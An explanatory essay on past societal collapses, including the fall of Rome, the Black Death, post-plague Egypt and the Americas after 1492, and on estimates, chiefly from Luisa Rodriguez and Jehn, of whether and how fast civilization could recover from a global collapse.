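In 476 a general named Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy. The kingdoms that replaced the western empire were smaller and weaker, and town life declined across much of the region. Britain, which Rome had stopped governing around 410, suffered some of the worst losses. Within a few decades people there had largely stopped using coins, making pottery on a wheel and building with mortared stone. The city of Rome, which may once have had a million inhabitants, shrank to a few tens of thousands.

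How long the recovery took depends on what one measures. English kings were minting coins again by the seventh century, but London probably didn't regain its Roman population until the twelfth or thirteenth. No western European city had a million people again until London did in about 1800, and Rome itself didn't reach a million again until the 1930s.

Much of Roman civilization survived elsewhere. The Church kept Latin and some of its literature alive in the West. In the East, the empire kept collecting taxes and fielding armies, and its capital, Constantinople, did not fall to the Ottomans until 1453. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* uses skeletons to estimate how long people lived in one eastern city. A 20-year-old there could expect to live about 22 more years under the Roman Empire and about 20 or 21 more in the Byzantine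 centuries that followed.

The eastern survivors later helped the West recover. In the 530s, scholars in Constantinople compiled centuries of Roman law. Teachers in Bologna began lecturing on this collection in the late eleventh century, and it became the basis of legal systems across Europe. Western scholars also recovered many Greek works on medicine and mathematics by translating them from Arabic. They would have had to work out much of this again if the collapse had reached Constantinople and Baghdad.

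Nobody restored the Western Roman Empire, but its absence may not have been a loss in the long run. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that competition among Europe's many states helped bring about the industrial revolution. If he is right, the empire's permanent collapse helped make a richer society possible about 1,300 years later.

### The Black Death

The plague reached Europe in 1347. Within about five years it had killed 23% to 60% of the population, according to estimates in a draft the researcher Luisa Rodriguez posted on the EA Forum in 2022. That death rate was far higher than in most modern disasters, but governments kept working. In England, Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their old level, and royal justices fined thousands of workers who asked for more. By 1356 an English army was winning battles in France again.

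The survivors shared the same fields, animals and tools among far fewer people. Labour was scarce, so workers could bargain, and over the next century the real wages of English labourers roughly doubled. Serfdom gradually died out in England. But the plague kept returning, and the population didn't regain its earlier size until at least the seventeenth century. In the radiocarbon data, this would look like a long and severe downturn, even though England never lost its king, courts or Church.

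Egypt did much worse than England after the Black Death. Its farmers depended on canals and dykes along the Nile, which needed large work crews every year. The historian Stuart Borsch argues that after the plague there were too few workers to maintain them, so harvests shrank and many survivors became poorer. An English village that lost half its people could still farm half its land, but losing half of a canal system could leave more than half the fields without water. Modern power grids and factories are more like the canals, since they work only if enough specialists keep every part running.

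### Would enough people survive a modern collapse?

Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* considers what might follow several kinds of catastrophe. In the mildest, half the world's people die but buildings, roads and the climate are unharmed. Food, water and power systems might still fail. She expects survivors to fight over the remaining supplies, which would last some of them one to ten years. In that time they could learn to farm, hunt and gather. Several tens of millions would then be able to live this way indefinitely.

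Rodriguez considers extinction "exceedingly unlikely" in this case. She also thinks it very unlikely after a nuclear war or asteroid strike that killed 90% of people, destroyed infrastructure and severely cooled the climate. About 800 million people would still be alive at first, spread over many places, and some regions would suffer much less than others. She estimates that as few as 300 people might be enough to restore the population (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*).

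These are reasons to think the species would survive, even though most people would die. If tens of millions survived out of about 8 billion, about 99% would have died, including most who lived through the original disaster. Rodriguez describes her work as a first step, and much of it rests on judgement, since nobody has seen a modern city try to feed itself for ten years without fuel or electricity.

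### How long would it take to rebuild?

In her 2022 draft, Rodriguez considers a collapse so severe that people return to hunting and gathering. It took humans up to about 250,000 years to develop modern technology the first time. She guesses that books, tools and surviving knowledge would make redeveloping it 3 to 90 times faster. Her best guess is that this would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her more pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

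She then estimates the chance that humans would survive long enough to finish. Species related to ours have existed for about 870,000 years in her calculation, so she puts the annual risk of a natural extinction at 1 in 870,000. The chance of surviving for T years is then

(1 − 1/870,000)^T.

The formula gives about 99.99% for 100 years and 96% for 33,000 years, close to her published range of 97% to 99.99%. But it assumes that people will certainly recover unless something kills them all first. A surviving society stuck at a medieval level would count as one that had not recovered yet. The calculation is therefore not evidence against the view that a lack of fuel, for example, would stop progress altogether.

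In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) divides recovery into three stages: about 2,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to settled farming, 2,500 from there to a complex preindustrial state, and 500 to reach the level of today's rich countries. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The second stage has the best evidence, from the growth of complex societies in 23 parts of the world. For the first, Jehn relies partly on the population downturns that Riris and colleagues studied. He writes that most took 100 to 500 years to recover from, but in their paper fewer than a third lasted that long. More seriously, farmers who recover from a drought haven't had to reinvent farming, so the length of a downturn is weak evidence of how long that would take.

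Jehn's figures also describe a fairly smooth recovery in a stable climate, and he is unsure whether people would industrialize again. Several peoples invented farming independently after the last ice age, which suggests that people would do so again. But industrialization began only once, in Britain, and then spread. Historians still disagree about whether Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing, or whether Britain's combination of cheap coal, high wages and scientific culture was rare luck.

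In Rodriguez's draft, the estimated time to another industrial revolution depends heavily on how likely farming societies were to industrialize. If they had an even chance of doing so within 10,000 years, another industrial revolution would probably follow within 30,000. If they had only a 10% chance, the average wait would be about 90,000 years. We have only one example of an industrial revolution, so there is no good way to choose between these figures. Rodriguez expects survivors to do better than the first farmers, because they would know that engines and electricity were possible.

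### Fuel, metals and lost skills

Bostrom's worry about depleted resources probably applies less to metals than to fuel. A reader of Jehn's article notes that landfills and cities contain large amounts of refined metal. Survivors could melt down steel beams instead of mining ore.

Fuel is harder to replace because burning it destroys it, but a lot of coal remains near the surface. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, which Rodriguez says was twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. Survivors without modern machines would dig much more slowly, and abandoned pits may flood. They would have to live near the coal or find a way to move it. Still, they could start small and get some of their energy from charcoal, water wheels and windmills. Rodriguez is much less confident that enough easy coal would remain after several collapses.

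Skills can disappear even when examples of the finished product survive. Europeans mostly stopped making concrete after Rome fell, even though the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing, and modern cement dates from 1824. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described people in the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, who could no longer build seagoing canoes. Small groups are especially vulnerable because a few deaths can remove everyone who has a particular skill.

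Books offer some protection that the canoe builders didn't have. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including some 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper lasts longest. A surviving textbook could explain germs, crop rotation or how to generate electricity. It would be less help with skills that people learn mainly by practice, such as surgery. A growing share of technical knowledge also exists only in digital form, which survivors could not read without working computers and electricity.

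During the Bosnian war, civilians improvised floating generators from car parts, and prisoners in the Second World War made radios from razor blades, pencils and scrap wire. But these people had grown up with electricity and used parts that others had made. The survivors' grandchildren would have neither advantage after a collapse, so much would depend on what the survivors did in the first few decades. A society that had already lost practical skills to AI would start in a worse position.

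Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* describes a 2026 project led by Celia Blanco that simulated ten possible futures for 1,000 years, 200 times each. Some civilizations never collapsed, while others collapsed and recovered repeatedly. Two of the numbers that mattered most were how fast a civilization used up its resources and how much of the civilization came back after a collapse. The researchers had to choose the amount that came back themselves, so the simulation can show why that amount matters but not how much of a real civilization would recover.

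### No past collapse was global

Every collapse in this record was local or regional. That is the strongest reason to distrust it as a guide to a worldwide collapse, which would leave nobody to send food, teachers or spare parts. After Rome fell, the western kingdoms could learn from Constantinople and Baghdad. West Germany had American aid after 1945. Egypt and Assyria survived even the collapse at the end of the Bronze Age, which brought down several states that depended on one another's trade.

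The Americas after 1492 are the closest precedent for a worldwide collapse, because their people had lived with almost no contact with other continents. In many places disease, war and forced labour killed most of the population, and numbers stayed low for centuries. The Aztec and Inca states never returned. This precedent is worrying, but conquest did much to prevent recovery. A worldwide collapse would leave no intact foreign empire to conquer the survivors or to help them.

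A second problem is survivorship bias. Everyone who studies the past descends from people who survived it and lives in a society rich enough to support historians. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each of which suffered a worldwide collapse 10,000 years ago. On 900 of them, people died out or never rebuilt. Only the other 100 have historians, all of whom would find that their own civilization had recovered. They might conclude that recovery was nearly certain, when the true rate was one in ten. Rodriguez's estimate of the natural extinction risk has the same weakness, since only a surviving species can measure how long it has survived.

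This bias affects the regional evidence much less, because people elsewhere survive a local collapse and can discover it later. The Norse farmers of Greenland, for example, disappeared in the fifteenth century, and archaeologists have excavated their abandoned churches. The record can therefore show that regional collapses usually ended in some kind of recovery, but we can't use it to estimate how often societies would recover from a global one.

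A worldwide collapse would also leave many separate groups of survivors, and only one of them would have to eventually rebuild an industrial society for civilization to recover. If there were 20 groups, each with an independent 20% chance of rebuilding, the probability that all of them would fail is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If a single obstacle decided the outcome for every group, the probability that all would fail would be 80%. A permanent collapse is therefore most plausible when the obstacles to rebuilding would affect every group at once.

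Climate change might prevent recovery, and it is the main reason Rodriguez has become more pessimistic since she wrote her draft. Severe warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. But warming would prevent recovery everywhere only if places that are now too cold for farming, such as northern Canada and Siberia, also became too hot for it or had soil too poor for crops.
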